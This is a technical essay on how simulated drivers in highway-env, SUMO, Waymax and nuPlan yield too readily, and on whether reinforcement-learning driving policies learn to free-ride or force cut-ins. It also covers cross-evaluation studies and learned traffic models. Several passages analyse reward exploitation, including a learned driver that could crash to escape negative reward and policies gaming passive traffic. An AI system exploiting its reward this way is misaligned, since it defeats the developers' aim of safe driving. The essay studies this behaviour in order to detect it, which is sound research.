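A MOBIL driver would never have made the cut-in above, because it would require the car behind to brake at 52 m/s², and highway-env sets the limit, $b_{\text{safe}}$, at 2 m/s². With the same speeds and IDM settings, the driver would need a gap of about 61 m. But MOBIL doesn't restrict the ego vehicle, because the policy chooses its own maneuvers. In Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, each simulated car runs the check only for its own lane changes. The ego vehicle can therefore take a gap a quarter of the size a simulated driver would accept, and the IDM car behind it will make room.

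Under MOBIL, a policy could also finish training with very little practice at being cut off. Before a simulated car moves in front of the ego vehicle, it calculates how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake if it were an IDM car, and stays in its lane if the answer is more than 2 m/s². This check encourages free-riding, although the politeness factor in highway-env is 0 and its drivers otherwise ignore how their lane changes affect other drivers.

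The incentive condition also lets the follower yield by changing lanes. Once the ego vehicle has cut in, staying behind it means hard braking, so almost any free lane offers a large gain. A highway-env car checks once a second whether to change lanes, and if the next lane is clear, it may move over and leave its lane to the ego vehicle.

### Softer versions of the IDM

The IDM brakes too hard in mild cut-ins. Human drivers, Kesting and colleagues argue, rely on the car ahead not making an emergency stop without reason, and so tolerate a short gap for a while. To capture this, they calculate a second acceleration under the assumption that neither car will change its acceleration over the next few seconds. They call this the constant-acceleration heuristic. For a slower leader that holds its speed, it gives

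$$a_{\text{CAH}} = -\frac{\Delta v^2}{2s}$$

which is just enough braking to avoid a crash. When the IDM brakes harder than this, the new model blends the two:

$$a_{\text{new}} = 0.01\,a_{\text{IDM}} + 0.99\left[a_{\text{CAH}} - b\tanh\frac{a_{\text{CAH}}-a_{\text{IDM}}}{b}\right]$$

The weight of 0.99 is a setting called the "coolness factor". At this value, only 1 percent of the IDM's braking enters directly. The bracketed term is the necessary braking plus, at most, the comfortable rate $b$.

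In one simulation, a car cuts in 10 m ahead of another at the same speed, 80 km/h. The IDM car briefly brakes at the maximum of 8 m/s², while the new model never brakes harder than 2 m/s². In a harsher test, the car behind is going 110 km/h. Both models brake near the maximum at first and avoid the crash, the IDM with 5.5 m to spare and the new model with 4 m. A driver who reacted after one second would have had only 1.7 m left to lose 30 km/h, and would have hit the other car at a relative speed of about 24 km/h.

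With the settings of the worked cut-in, the blended formula gives an initial acceleration of about −5.8 m/s² instead of −52 m/s². Constant braking at that rate would remove the speed difference in 8.6 m, so the ego vehicle still cuts in safely. The braking looks more human, but the follower still yields without delay because the heuristic also assumes a reaction time of zero. If the reward penalizes making others brake hard, the softer model reduces the penalty for forcing a cut-in.

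Kesting and colleagues designed the model for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and it has run in real test cars. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a textbook chapter, observes that the original IDM also uses the same inputs that these systems get from their sensors, and drives similarly. An IDM driver is therefore more like cruise control than like a person, because its attention never lapses.

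highway-env also includes drivers labeled "aggressive" and "defensive". They replace the IDM formula with a weighted sum of the speed error, the closing speed and the shortfall in the gap. In the worked cut-in, the default weights give roughly −20 m/s² for the aggressive driver and −80 for the defensive one. Since the simulator limits both to −6, they brake identically at first. Its option for varying the IDM drivers changes only the exponent $\delta$, between 3.5 and 4.5. This affects how they accelerate on a free road, and changes their response to the cut-in by less than 0.3 m/s². A developer could use either option to diversify traffic without producing a single driver who refuses to yield.

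### Braking caps, time steps and crashes

The simulator's braking cap determines how close a cut-in can be. highway-env limits all acceleration and braking to 6 m/s². In SUMO, the normal braking rate for cars is 4.5 m/s², but SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* explains that IDM cars keep to it less strictly than cars using the default model. Their hard limit is a separate emergency rate, which that page puts at 9 m/s² by default. SUMO's *Safety* instead gives the default emergency rate as equal to the normal one. The difference matters for a forced merge, as the gaps needed at a closing speed of 10 m/s show:

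| Braking cap | Where it applies | Gap needed without delay | Gap needed with 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s² | SUMO, if the emergency rate equals the normal rate | 11.1 m | 21.1 m |
| 6 m/s² | highway-env | 8.3 m | 18.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | Tests by Kesting and colleagues | 6.3 m | 16.3 m |
| 9 m/s² | SUMO, with the higher emergency rate | 5.6 m | 15.6 m |

A lower cap makes the policy leave more room, but the difference between the two columns is always 10 m. For comparison, Fu and colleagues set the limit for feasible acceleration in Waymax at 6 m/s², roughly the largest value they found in recordings of Waymo's own vehicles.

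A simulated driver can respond only when the simulator updates it, so its reaction time depends on the time step. In SUMO, the reaction time is at least one step, which is 1 second by default. A developer who shortens the step to 0.1 seconds for finer control also makes the drivers react almost instantly. SUMO can keep the 1-second interval between decisions, but each decision then uses the state from one simulation step earlier, so a driver whose next decision falls right after a cut-in still responds within 0.1 seconds.

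Simulators also handle crashes differently. By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap falls below a car's minimum gap, normally 2.5 m, so some near misses count as collisions. It then moves the car behind to the next stretch of road on its route. If that car is the ego vehicle, a reward for progress could encourage rear-ending other cars unless the developer adds a penalty or ends the episode. SUMO checks for collisions within junctions only if the user switches this on. Without the check, a policy could drive through crossing traffic without penalty.

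SUMO also runs safety checks on commands sent from outside, including those from a learned policy. These commands can cause a crash only if the user disables the checks on speed and lane changes. With the checks on, the ego vehicle can rely on the simulator, as well as the other drivers, to prevent crashes.

According to Farama, the reward in highway-env's highway task favors high speed, keeping to the rightmost lanes and avoiding collisions. The collision penalty counts only the ego vehicle's own crashes, so the policy is not penalized when its cut-in forces other cars to brake or makes two cars collide further back.

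SUMO has settings that make its drivers less accommodating. A developer can set them to ignore particular vehicles, and a test for forcing could use this to include a driver who keeps going. SUMO also offers an extended IDM with parameters for driving errors. But the developer has to choose these settings, and the default drivers are built to avoid crashes.

### When an IDM driver does not yield

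An IDM car yields only to the car it counts as its leader. In an older copy of the code, Farama's *Source code for highway_env.road.road*, the leader is the nearest vehicle ahead whose center lies in the lane or within 1 m of its edge. If a car is 2 m wide, the driver behind starts to react when its side touches the lane line. The policy could learn to open a gap by drifting to the line and waiting.

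When two cars are side by side, the rule also makes the other car brake as hard as it can if the ego vehicle's center is slightly ahead of its own. If the ego vehicle's center is slightly behind, the other car doesn't react at all, and steering into its lane causes a crash. A policy can learn to pull slightly ahead before changing lanes. That would be sensible among people too, but a human driver would not switch from ignoring the ego vehicle to full braking over a difference of a few centimeters.

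A crossing car becomes the IDM car's leader only when it reaches the IDM car's lane. highway-env then counts only the crossing car's speed along that lane, so it treats a car crossing at a right angle as a stationary obstacle. Suppose an IDM car approaches at 15 m/s and the ego vehicle crosses 15 m ahead. With braking capped at 6 m/s², the IDM car needs almost 19 m to stop, so it will hit the ego vehicle at 6.7 m/s unless the ego vehicle has left the lane by then. A policy can therefore learn to be careful at crossings from the same driver model that lets it force merges.

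highway-env handles right of way at intersections with an additional rule, which Farama's *Road regulation* describes. When the simulator predicts a conflict, it picks the car that must yield and sets that car's target speed to zero until the conflict is over. A policy with priority could come to expect that crossing traffic will always stop.

Some failures to yield are unintended results of the simulator's code. Farama's *Neighbour vehicles* explains that, until version 1.12, highway-env searched for a leader only on the current road segment, so it missed a car directly ahead if that car was just past the segment's end. The original merge, roundabout and intersection environments keep this behavior so that older results can be reproduced, while newer versions also search connected segments. A policy may therefore learn different habits in the old and new versions of the same merge.

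In Waymax and nuPlan, an IDM car can change its speed but not its path. If the ego vehicle stops across that path, the IDM car stops and waits behind it, whereas a person might drive around. In Waymax, the path comes from the recording, including any lane changes. An IDM car repeating a recorded lane change could steer into the side of an ego vehicle that wasn't there in the recording, because IDM brakes only for vehicles ahead.

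*nuPlan-R* suggests that IDM cars' failure to respond to traffic beside them leads to more collisions with the ego vehicle. In its tests, the same planner drove for eight seconds at a time in difficult nuPlan scenes. The rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle was 2.33 percent among IDM cars and 1.53 percent among replayed ones. Collisions between the other cars were less frequent with the IDM, at 0.17 percent compared with 0.40 percent in the replay. The paper attributes the ego vehicle's extra collisions to delayed reactions, since an IDM car responds only to the car ahead. In Waymax, Fu and colleagues found fewer collisions with IDM cars than with replayed ones, though a policy trained among IDM cars did badly once the other cars stopped reacting. Whether IDM traffic leads to more or fewer collisions than a recording thus depends on the scene and on how the simulator picks each car's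 path and leader.

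## Tests against drivers the policy did not train with

A policy can do well among the simulated drivers it trained with only because it has learned their habits. Cross-evaluation checks for this by testing the policy among simulated drivers of another kind. In the tests so far, policies trained among IDM cars did worse than other policies when tested among different drivers, but the results are stronger evidence of free-riding than of forcing maneuvers.

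### How to read a cross-evaluation

If a policy collides more often among new drivers, it may depend on the old drivers' habits, or the new drivers may be harder for any policy to deal with. To tell these apart, a tester needs another policy that trained among the new drivers. Write $c_{ij}$ for the collision rate of a policy that trained with driver model $i$ and meets model $j$ in the test. With $I$ for IDM cars and $P$ for log playback, the useful quantity is

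$$D = (c_{IP} - c_{II}) - (c_{PP} - c_{PI})$$

The left bracket is the increase in collisions for the IDM-trained policy when recorded cars replace IDM cars, and the right bracket is the corresponding increase for the playback-trained policy. If recorded cars were equally harder for both policies to drive among, the two increases would be similar and $D$ would be near zero.

Cross-evaluation also shows whether training worked. Let $J_I(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy among IDM cars. If training among IDM cars found the best policy for that traffic, then

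$$J_I(\pi_I) \ge J_I(\pi_P)$$

because no policy can beat the best one. A policy that had found a profitable exploit of IDM drivers should therefore win among IDM drivers and lose elsewhere. If it loses in both places, it probably never learned to drive well.

### IDM cars and recorded cars in Waymax

Fu and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, as a small part of the work that introduced Waymax. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each action combined acceleration and steering. Each scene started from one second of a real recording and then ran for eight seconds. At each time step, the policy lost 1 point for being in a collision and 1 point for being off the road, and it could not gain any points.

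They trained one set of policies among IDM cars and another among recorded cars, with three random seeds each, and tested both sets in both kinds of traffic:

| Trained among | Tested among | Collision rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Route progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | IDM cars | 6.50 ± 0.31 | 3.74 ± 0.90 | 178 ± 6 |
| IDM cars | Recorded cars | 25.15 ± 0.76 | 4.91 ± 0.41 | 163 ± 5 |
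| Recorded cars | IDM cars | 4.91 ± 0.70 | 4.31 ± 1.09 | 215 ± 38 |
| Recorded cars | Recorded cars | 8.67 ± 0.97 | 5.16 ± 1.00 | 194 ± 27 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across seeds. Route progress compares the distance the policy drove with the distance the human driver drove in the recording, so a value above 100 means the policy drove further.

Replacing IDM cars with recorded ones raised the collision rate of the IDM-trained policy by 18.65 points and that of the playback-trained policy by 3.76 points. $D$ is therefore 14.89 points, far more than the variation between seeds. (The paper describes the IDM-trained policy's collision rate as more than four times higher among recorded cars, but its figures give a factor of 3.9.) Both policies' off-road rates rose by only about one point. The IDM-trained policy could follow a road about as well as the playback-trained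 policy, so its weakness was in dealing with other cars.

### Why this looks like free-riding

Fu and colleagues believe that the policy tends to "overfit or exploit" the easier IDM cars. Overfitting and exploitation are different failures, and the results give some evidence about which is more likely.

The reward did not encourage the policy to force its way in, because merging sooner or getting further earned nothing. The best possible return was zero whether the ego vehicle went first or last. The IDM-trained policy also made less progress than the playback-trained one, whereas a policy that had learned to make others give way should have made more. However, the playback-trained policy's progress varied so much between seeds that this comparison is weak evidence.

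Even among IDM cars, the traffic it had trained in, the IDM-trained policy collided more often than the playback-trained policy, at 6.50 percent compared with 4.91 percent. With three seeds per setting, this difference of 1.59 points is suggestive but not firm. It shrinks to about one point if leaving the road also counts as a failure, because the playback-trained policy did that slightly more often. Still, the IDM-trained policy showed no sign of the advantage among IDM cars that a successful exploit would bring.

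Free-riding explains how training among IDM cars could produce a worse policy even for IDM traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is heading for a collision and does nothing, and the other car prevents the crash with probability $q$. If a crash carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty for ignoring the danger is $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.98 (a number picked for illustration), the policy receives one penalty for every 50 dangers it ignores. Braking is then better by only 0.02, a difference that errors in the network's estimates can easily hide. A recorded car doesn't react, so nearly every ignored danger leads to a penalty, and the network learns to brake much sooner.

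The DQN policies were not strong drivers. By comparison, a network trained by behavior cloning had a collision rate of 4.59 percent among IDM cars and left the road in only 1.11 percent of scenes. Fu and colleagues, who trained both, deliberately kept their designs simple and expected later work to improve the results considerably. A better learning method might have learned more from the IDM cars, or it might have found an exploit that DQN missed.

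### Collisions that only a recording would cause

Recorded cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle, so human drivers in those cars would have prevented some of the collisions in the 25.15 percent. The playback-trained policy also drove among recorded cars, and it collided in 8.67 percent of scenes. If collisions that a human would have prevented were equally common for both policies, they could account for at most 8.67 of the 25.15 points. At least 16.48 points would then be due to the policy's own driving errors.

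But artificial collisions may be more common for the IDM-trained policy. A policy trained among recordings can learn not to slow down in front of another car, because the car behind never brakes, whereas a policy trained among IDM cars learns that the car behind always brakes. The IDM-trained policy's lower progress suggests that it might slow down more, and if it does, a recorded car will sometimes hit it from behind. Waymax counts any overlap between two cars as a collision, regardless of which car caused it. The lower progress is evidence against forcing, but it also makes the collision rate among recorded cars harder to interpret.

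Real drivers brake more often than a recording and less reliably than an IDM car. The IDM-trained policy's collision rate among human drivers would therefore probably lie between 6.50 and 25.15 percent, which is too wide a range to be very useful. Sorting the collisions by which car ran into which would narrow the range, because when the ego vehicle drives into the back of a stopped car, it doesn't matter that the other car is a recording.

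### Eight driver models from one set of recordings

Waymax compares a driver that always brakes for a car ahead with one that never reacts. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built eight driver models, trained policies with each, and tested every policy with every model.

The data came from highD, a set of drone recordings with about 110,000 vehicle trajectories on German motorways. The training partners were built from 40 of the 60 recordings, and the test drivers from the other 20. So even test drivers of the same type as a policy's training partners were built from different data.

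Three of the models are rule-based and use MOBIL for lane changes. To follow the car ahead, one uses IDM and the other two use the older Gipps and Krauß formulas, which set a speed that is safe if that car brakes. Three are neural networks trained on the recordings: a simple network that outputs one action (MLP), one that outputs a range of likely actions (MDN), and one that also takes the last few moments of driving as input (Attention). The remaining two, Unif and Unif-W, accelerate and steer at random, and Unif-W swerves more sharply.

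Jiang and colleagues first let each model drive all the cars on a simulated motorway:

| Driver model | Type | Crash rate (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Rule-based | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Krauß | Rule-based | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| MLP | Learned from data | 63.13 | 75.36 |
| MDN | Learned from data | 49.35 | 41.17 |
| Attention | Learned from data | 44.60 | 4.99 |
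| Unif | Random | 90.75 | 52.24 |
| Unif-W | Random | 98.17 | 87.16 |

The IDM drivers almost never crashed, even though they followed each other very closely. The fitted values imply a median time headway of about 0.37 seconds, which would be reckless for a person. An IDM car can follow this closely because it reacts without delay.

The policies were again DQNs, trained in highway-env on a three-lane road with 20 other cars. The reward favored driving fast, keeping to the rightmost lane and avoiding collisions, so a policy could earn more reward by pushing past other cars. Jiang and colleagues trained each policy for 40,000 steps with each of three seeds. They then ran 100 test episodes for each pairing of a policy with a test driver.

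The policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested among them. The policies trained with Gipps, Krauß, MLP, MDN and Attention drivers all earned more in the same test, and only the two trained with random drivers did not. As in Waymax, training among IDM cars did not produce the best policy for IDM traffic, and this time the reward encouraged exploits.

The training may have been too short to find any exploits. It ran for forty thousand steps, while large self-play projects run for billions. The discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions away counted for about 11 percent as much as an immediate one. A policy that plans so little ahead will miss any maneuver whose reward comes much later.

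### Difficult drivers as training partners

Policies trained with rule-based drivers generally did worst when tested with drivers learned from data, but policies trained with the learned drivers still did relatively well with rule-based ones.

This is likely because the learned drivers made so many mistakes. When a training partner may swerve into the ego vehicle or fail to brake, the policy can't free-ride by relying on the other car to avoid a collision. It learns to be cautious instead, and that caution still works when the other drivers are predictable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such partners have an effect similar to adversarial training, in which a policy practices against drivers chosen to make it fail.

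The random drivers crashed most often, but the policies that trained with them performed poorly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that difficult behavior must have enough structure for a policy to learn from it. If another car is equally likely to swerve left or right whatever the ego vehicle does, the policy gains very little by watching it closely.

The low rewards among learned drivers don't by themselves show whether a policy was relying on other cars to yield. The average reward combines speed, lane choice and collisions, so a policy with a low reward may have crashed often or may just have driven slowly in the left lane. Drivers that crash half the time when left to themselves will also cause some collisions that no policy could avoid. However, policies that had trained with learned drivers did better among them, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

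### Whether a realistic driver is a good partner

One might expect the most realistic driver model to be the best one to train with. Jiang and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely each model's driving resembled the recordings, using several common measures, and checking whether the most realistic model also produced the best policy. Let $R_i$ be the average reward of the policy trained with model $i$, taken over all eight test drivers. If a realism measure picks model $\hat{\imath}$, its regret is

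$$\text{Reg} = \frac{\max_i R_i - R_{\hat{\imath}}}{\max_i R_i - \min_i R_i}$$

A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best training partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

No measure did well consistently. The Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and spread of two sets of data, had a regret of 0.85 whenever the researchers summarized the trajectories by their principal components. When they used a neural network to summarize the trajectories, the regret ranged from 0 to 0.85 depending on the network's size, so a developer who relied on this measure could end up with nearly the best partner or nearly the worst.

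Another measure compares the distributions of speed, acceleration, distance and relative speed for simulated and real cars. It had a regret of 0.00 in the driving task. The MLP was the most realistic model by this measure, so it must have been the best training partner, or so close that rounding hides the difference. Yet the MLP crashed and left the road more often than any other model except the random ones. The random drivers also came out as more human than the IDM drivers, with divergences from the recordings of 0.05 and 0.06, compared with 0.31 for IDM. This can happen because the measure compares each quantity separately and doesn't account for whether a car brakes at the right moment.

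Jiang and colleagues repeated the study with a robot that takes an object from a person's hand, and the same measure had a regret of 1.00. The model selected by this measure was the worst training partner, even though its hand movements also looked among the most human to the researchers. The measure's good result in the driving task may therefore have been luck.

This is the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described for a cart and pole, here with simulated drivers. The study shows that a good realism score is not enough to call a driver model safe to train with. It doesn't show that realism is useless, partly because it defines a good partner by an average over eight test drivers. Two of them behaved at random and three others crashed about half the time, so a policy can raise its average by coping with traffic not found on real roads. The policy that does best on this mix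 might not do best among people.

### When learned traffic replaces IDM cars in a benchmark

Researchers can also cross-evaluate planners, the programs that choose the ego vehicle's path and speed. Many planners have published benchmark scores from driving among IDM cars, so researchers can replace the traffic and see which scores change. This measures how much a planner's score depends on IDM traffic, even if the planner never trained in it.

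PDM-Closed, which won the nuPlan challenge in 2023, follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. At each step, it assumes that the other cars will keep their current speed for four seconds. It uses IDM to generate 15 plans for the ego vehicle, simulates them, scores each for safety, progress and comfort, and carries out the best one. It cannot change lanes. In *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) report that it scored 92 out of 100 in closed-loop simulation, while two learned planners, PlanCNN and Urban Driver, scored 73 and 44.

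*nuPlan-R* retests such planners with traffic from a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into trajectories. The model controls the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and the rest replay their recordings. By one measure of how close cars come to colliding, this traffic was about four times nearer to the recordings than IDM traffic was. On a set of difficult scenes, the scores changed as follows:

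| Planner | Method | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 | −7.86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.07 | 67.44 | −8.63 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 | −4.77 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learning | 68.83 | 75.70 | +6.87 |
| PlanTF | Learning | 60.34 | 73.41 | +13.07 |
| UrbanDriver | Learning | 49.06 | 55.71 | +6.65 |
| GC-PGP | Learning | 42.80 | 46.13 | +3.33 |
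| RasterModel | Learning | 52.44 | 51.12 | −1.32 |
| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 68.80 | 85.85 | +17.05 |

The two PDM planners led in IDM traffic, but Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF overtook them in learned traffic. *nuPlan-R* concludes that rule-based planners benefit from the simplified behavior of IDM cars and that learned planners improve in more realistic traffic. Four of the five learned planners improved, while RasterModel's score fell slightly. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell only from 91.64 to 90.62 and was still the highest of any planner.

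None of the planners in this test used reinforcement learning. The learned ones trained on recordings of human driving. The original UrbanDriver used a method related to reinforcement learning, but *nuPlan-R* tests an open-loop version. PDM-Closed can't have learned an exploit because it isn't a learned planner. Its developers may have tuned it to do well among IDM cars, or its rules may suit traffic that follows similar rules. Its lower score in learned traffic shows that a high score among IDM cars can be misleading, but not that training among them leads to exploits.

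The replay of the human driver, which doesn't respond to anything, gained more than any planner. Learned traffic stays closer to the recording, partly because many of the cars replay it, so a planner that imitates recorded drivers is more likely to find the gaps those drivers found. The learned planners' gains, including PlanTF's 13 points, may therefore reflect a better match with the traffic as much as any skill in dealing with other drivers.

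In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and tested 14 planners. They argue that IDM traffic, which ignores cars in the next lane, is so passive that it can hide a planner's weaknesses and distort rankings. A policy that forces its way into a lane could benefit, because an IDM car won't close the gap to keep it out.

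*CaRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a nuPlan planner on 500 million samples. The planner scored 91.3 among recorded cars and 90.6 among IDM cars, the best of the learned planners in both. A planner that depended on other cars to yield should score noticeably lower among recorded cars, which never yield, but this one scored slightly higher. The imitation planners in the same comparison had more trouble moving from recorded to IDM traffic.

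That is reassuring, but the scenes may not have given the planner much opportunity to rely on other drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a planner can do very well on this set of scenes by following its lane and checking for collisions. If a planner rarely has to negotiate with other drivers, its tendency to force its way in can go unnoticed.

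### Self-play policies among unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues therefore built a harder test, BehaviorBench. They selected 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings in which cars cross paths, come close to colliding or have to change lanes, and another 1,000 at random. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane. The planner also scores zero if another car runs into the ego vehicle, because the episode ends before the ego vehicle reaches its goal. Scores from tests among recorded cars can therefore include artificial rear-end crashes, as in Waymax.

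One of the planners is a policy that learned by self-play, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. The tests put it among copies of itself, IDM cars, recorded cars and cars controlled by SMART, a model that learned from Waymo's recordings to predict how all the cars in a scene will move over the next half second. They also included "aggressive" and "cautious" drivers, which came from another self-play policy trained to drive in different styles. These are the scores in the difficult scenes:

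| Planner | PPO copies | IDM | SMART | Recorded | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.53 | 46.69 | 48.50 | 38.81 | 58.44 | 44.34 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.06 | 23.99 | 30.43 | 20.60 | 33.98 | 16.54 |
| PPO with PDM-Closed | 59.37 | 48.49 | 54.09 | 41.66 | 63.97 | 47.60 |

The PPO policy lost 12.84 points, or 22 percent of its score, when IDM cars replaced its copies. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents and fail to generalize. But PDM-Closed, which never trained with other drivers, also lost 5.07 points, or 17 percent of a much lower score. Most of the PPO policy's drop could therefore be due to IDM traffic being harder for any policy.

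The change to SMART traffic supports their conclusion better. The PPO policy lost 11.03 points while PDM-Closed gained 1.37, so SMART cars weren't harder in general. In the randomly selected scenes, the losses were much closer, at 7.57 points for the PPO policy and 5.93 for PDM-Closed. Dependence on familiar drivers thus seems to matter mainly where cars have to negotiate. "Fail to generalize" is also rather strong, since the PPO policy beat PDM-Closed in the difficult scenes with every kind of traffic.

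The PPO policy scored almost as high among aggressive drivers as among its own copies, and 14 points lower among cautious drivers. A policy that had learned to force others to yield would be expected to do worst among aggressive drivers. PDM-Closed also scored higher among aggressive drivers than among cautious ones, so the pattern may have little to do with exploits. Cautious cars could be slow and block the road, and a planner stuck behind them scores zero if it doesn't reach its goal. The aggressive drivers also learned by self-play, so they may have been more like the drivers the PPO policy trained with than their name suggests. Breaking down the lost points into collisions and missed goals would help to settle this.

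The combined planner in the last row uses PDM-Closed whenever at least one of its 15 plans scores above zero. Otherwise, the PPO policy proposes several actions, and the planner simulates each for one second before choosing. The other cars keep their current speed in this simulation, so an action scores zero if it would lead to a crash within that second unless someone brakes. The combined planner scored 5.28 points lower in SMART traffic than among PPO copies, less than half the drop of the PPO policy on its own. Part of the improvement may come from PDM-Closed doing some of the driving. But the check also directly penalizes forcing maneuvers, because the other cars in the simulation never yield. It misses crashes that happen after the first second. For example, a car that cuts in with a gap of 6 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s passes the check, but is hit after 1.2 seconds if the driver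 behind doesn't brake.

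## Driver models learned from data and how they can be exploited

An IDM car yields because its formula makes it brake for whatever is ahead. A driver model trained on recordings has no such formula, and a perfect one would yield only as often as people do. Real models can yield more often than that, and their errors are likely to be largest in the close, forced encounters that a policy can create at will.

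### How learned drivers train

In behavior cloning, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded situations $s$ and actions $a$. Training scores each action separately, and only in situations that a human driver reached, so the network gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) lists near-collisions and very aggressive merges among the situations that cloned drivers handle poorly.

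Closed-loop training lets the driver model drive for several seconds, then adjusts it based on the result. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues) compares two methods. One penalizes the distance between the simulated and recorded positions at every step, and traces late errors back to the early actions that caused them. The other adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish simulated driving from recorded driving, while the driver model learns to produce driving that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

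They trained on sixteen hours of drone recordings from German motorway entries and exits, where drivers merge constantly. In the tests, each model controlled about 26 cars at once for up to ten seconds:

| Driver model | Cars that collided (%) | Time off the road (%) | Average distance from recorded path (m) | Mismatch in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5.31 | 17.64 |
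| Behavior cloning | 2.67 | 6.42 | 2.22 | 8.02 |
| Closed loop, position penalty | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Closed loop, position penalty and discriminator | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| The same with a collision penalty | 0.17 | 2.28 | 1.47 | 2.35 |

Closed-loop training made the cloned drivers safer and more humanlike. Adding a collision penalty more than halved the remaining collisions, but the cars left the road more often and accelerated less like human-driven cars. Bitzer and colleagues conclude that such a penalty can make simulated driving less realistic.

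The penalty might also make the drivers yield too much. Real drivers on these roads almost never collide, so fewer collisions are realistic. But people sometimes avoid a collision by holding their speed until the other driver gives up, whereas the penalty encourages any response that prevents the crash, whoever caused the danger. A model trained this way could learn to always yield. Bitzer and colleagues did not measure how often their cars yield, so this is a conjecture.

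Konstantinidis and colleagues use the discriminator differently. They turn its output into a reward and train the driver model on it by self-play:

$$\tilde r = \log D - \log(1-D)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from a recording. If $D$ is 0.2, each step earns about −1.4 points. A simulated driver with 40 steps left would lose about 55 points by driving on. It can exploit its own training by crashing, because a collision ends its run and avoids that loss.

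An earlier system prevented this by adding 5 to every reward, which makes the same step worth +3.6. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the added amount during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. In both systems, a number the developer picks affects how much the simulated driver will do to avoid a crash. With a high target, the driver has a strong reason to brake even for a car that had no right to cut in.

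*LitSim* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replays the other cars' recordings and hands a car to a learned policy only when the software predicts a conflict, until the conflict is over. In the paper's illustration, that car brakes and yields to the ego vehicle. The learned policy could also go first, since it may reach the crossing point earlier or later than the recorded car did, but its reward discourages collisions and close approaches. Xin and colleagues built the system for testing. A driving policy trained in it might learn that a recorded car on course to hit it becomes cooperative as soon as a crash is likely.

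### Why completed merges mislead a model

Recordings contain many completed merges, but a driver who edges toward a gap usually completes the merge if the driver behind slows, and otherwise backs out. A model that learns from completed merges is therefore trained mostly on examples in which the driver behind yielded.

Suppose 100 drivers edge toward a gap. In 60 cases the follower slows, and 57 of those drivers merge. In the other 40 cases the follower keeps going, and only 2 merge. Write $Y$ for "the follower yields" and $M$ for "the merge takes place". Among the recorded merges, the share of followers who yielded is

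$$P(Y \mid M) = \frac{57}{57+2} \approx 0.97$$

Now suppose a policy merges every time, whatever the follower does. If followers decide as before, the share who yield is

$$P(Y \mid do(M)) = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60$$

*do* is standard notation for an intervention, in which someone sets the value of $M$ instead of observing it. If a merge scores +100 and a collision −500, a planner that relies on the first number would predict a gain of about 80 points per attempt but actually lose 140.

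*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows the same error in a simulation. Two cars approach a collision point from 15 m away, a human car at 8 m/s and a robot car at 5 m/s. The human car would arrive first and has the right of way, but the robot car accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. A model predicts the human car's path from the robot car's full planned path, and in its predictions the human always yields and the cars never collide. In thousands of simulated runs of the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

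The human car in this experiment was an IDM car with random noise, so the error doesn't come from a bad driver model. In the simulated traffic the prediction is based on, both cars react to each other, and a car in the robot's position accelerates like that mainly when the other has already begun to slow. The acceleration is therefore evidence that the other car is yielding, but not when a planner decides to accelerate regardless. Tang and colleagues compare the conditional prediction to a driver who has been told the robot car's plan in advance.

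Tang and colleagues then looked for this foresight in Trajectron++, a leading prediction network, using real recordings from the nuScenes dataset. What another car does in the next two seconds cannot depend on what the ego vehicle does after that. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds into three parts and calculated how much each part contributed to the accuracy of predictions for the first two seconds. For the predicted end position, the first part contributed 3.3 cm and each later part about 1.1 cm. When they blocked the path by which the whole plan reached the network, the later contributions fell to zero.

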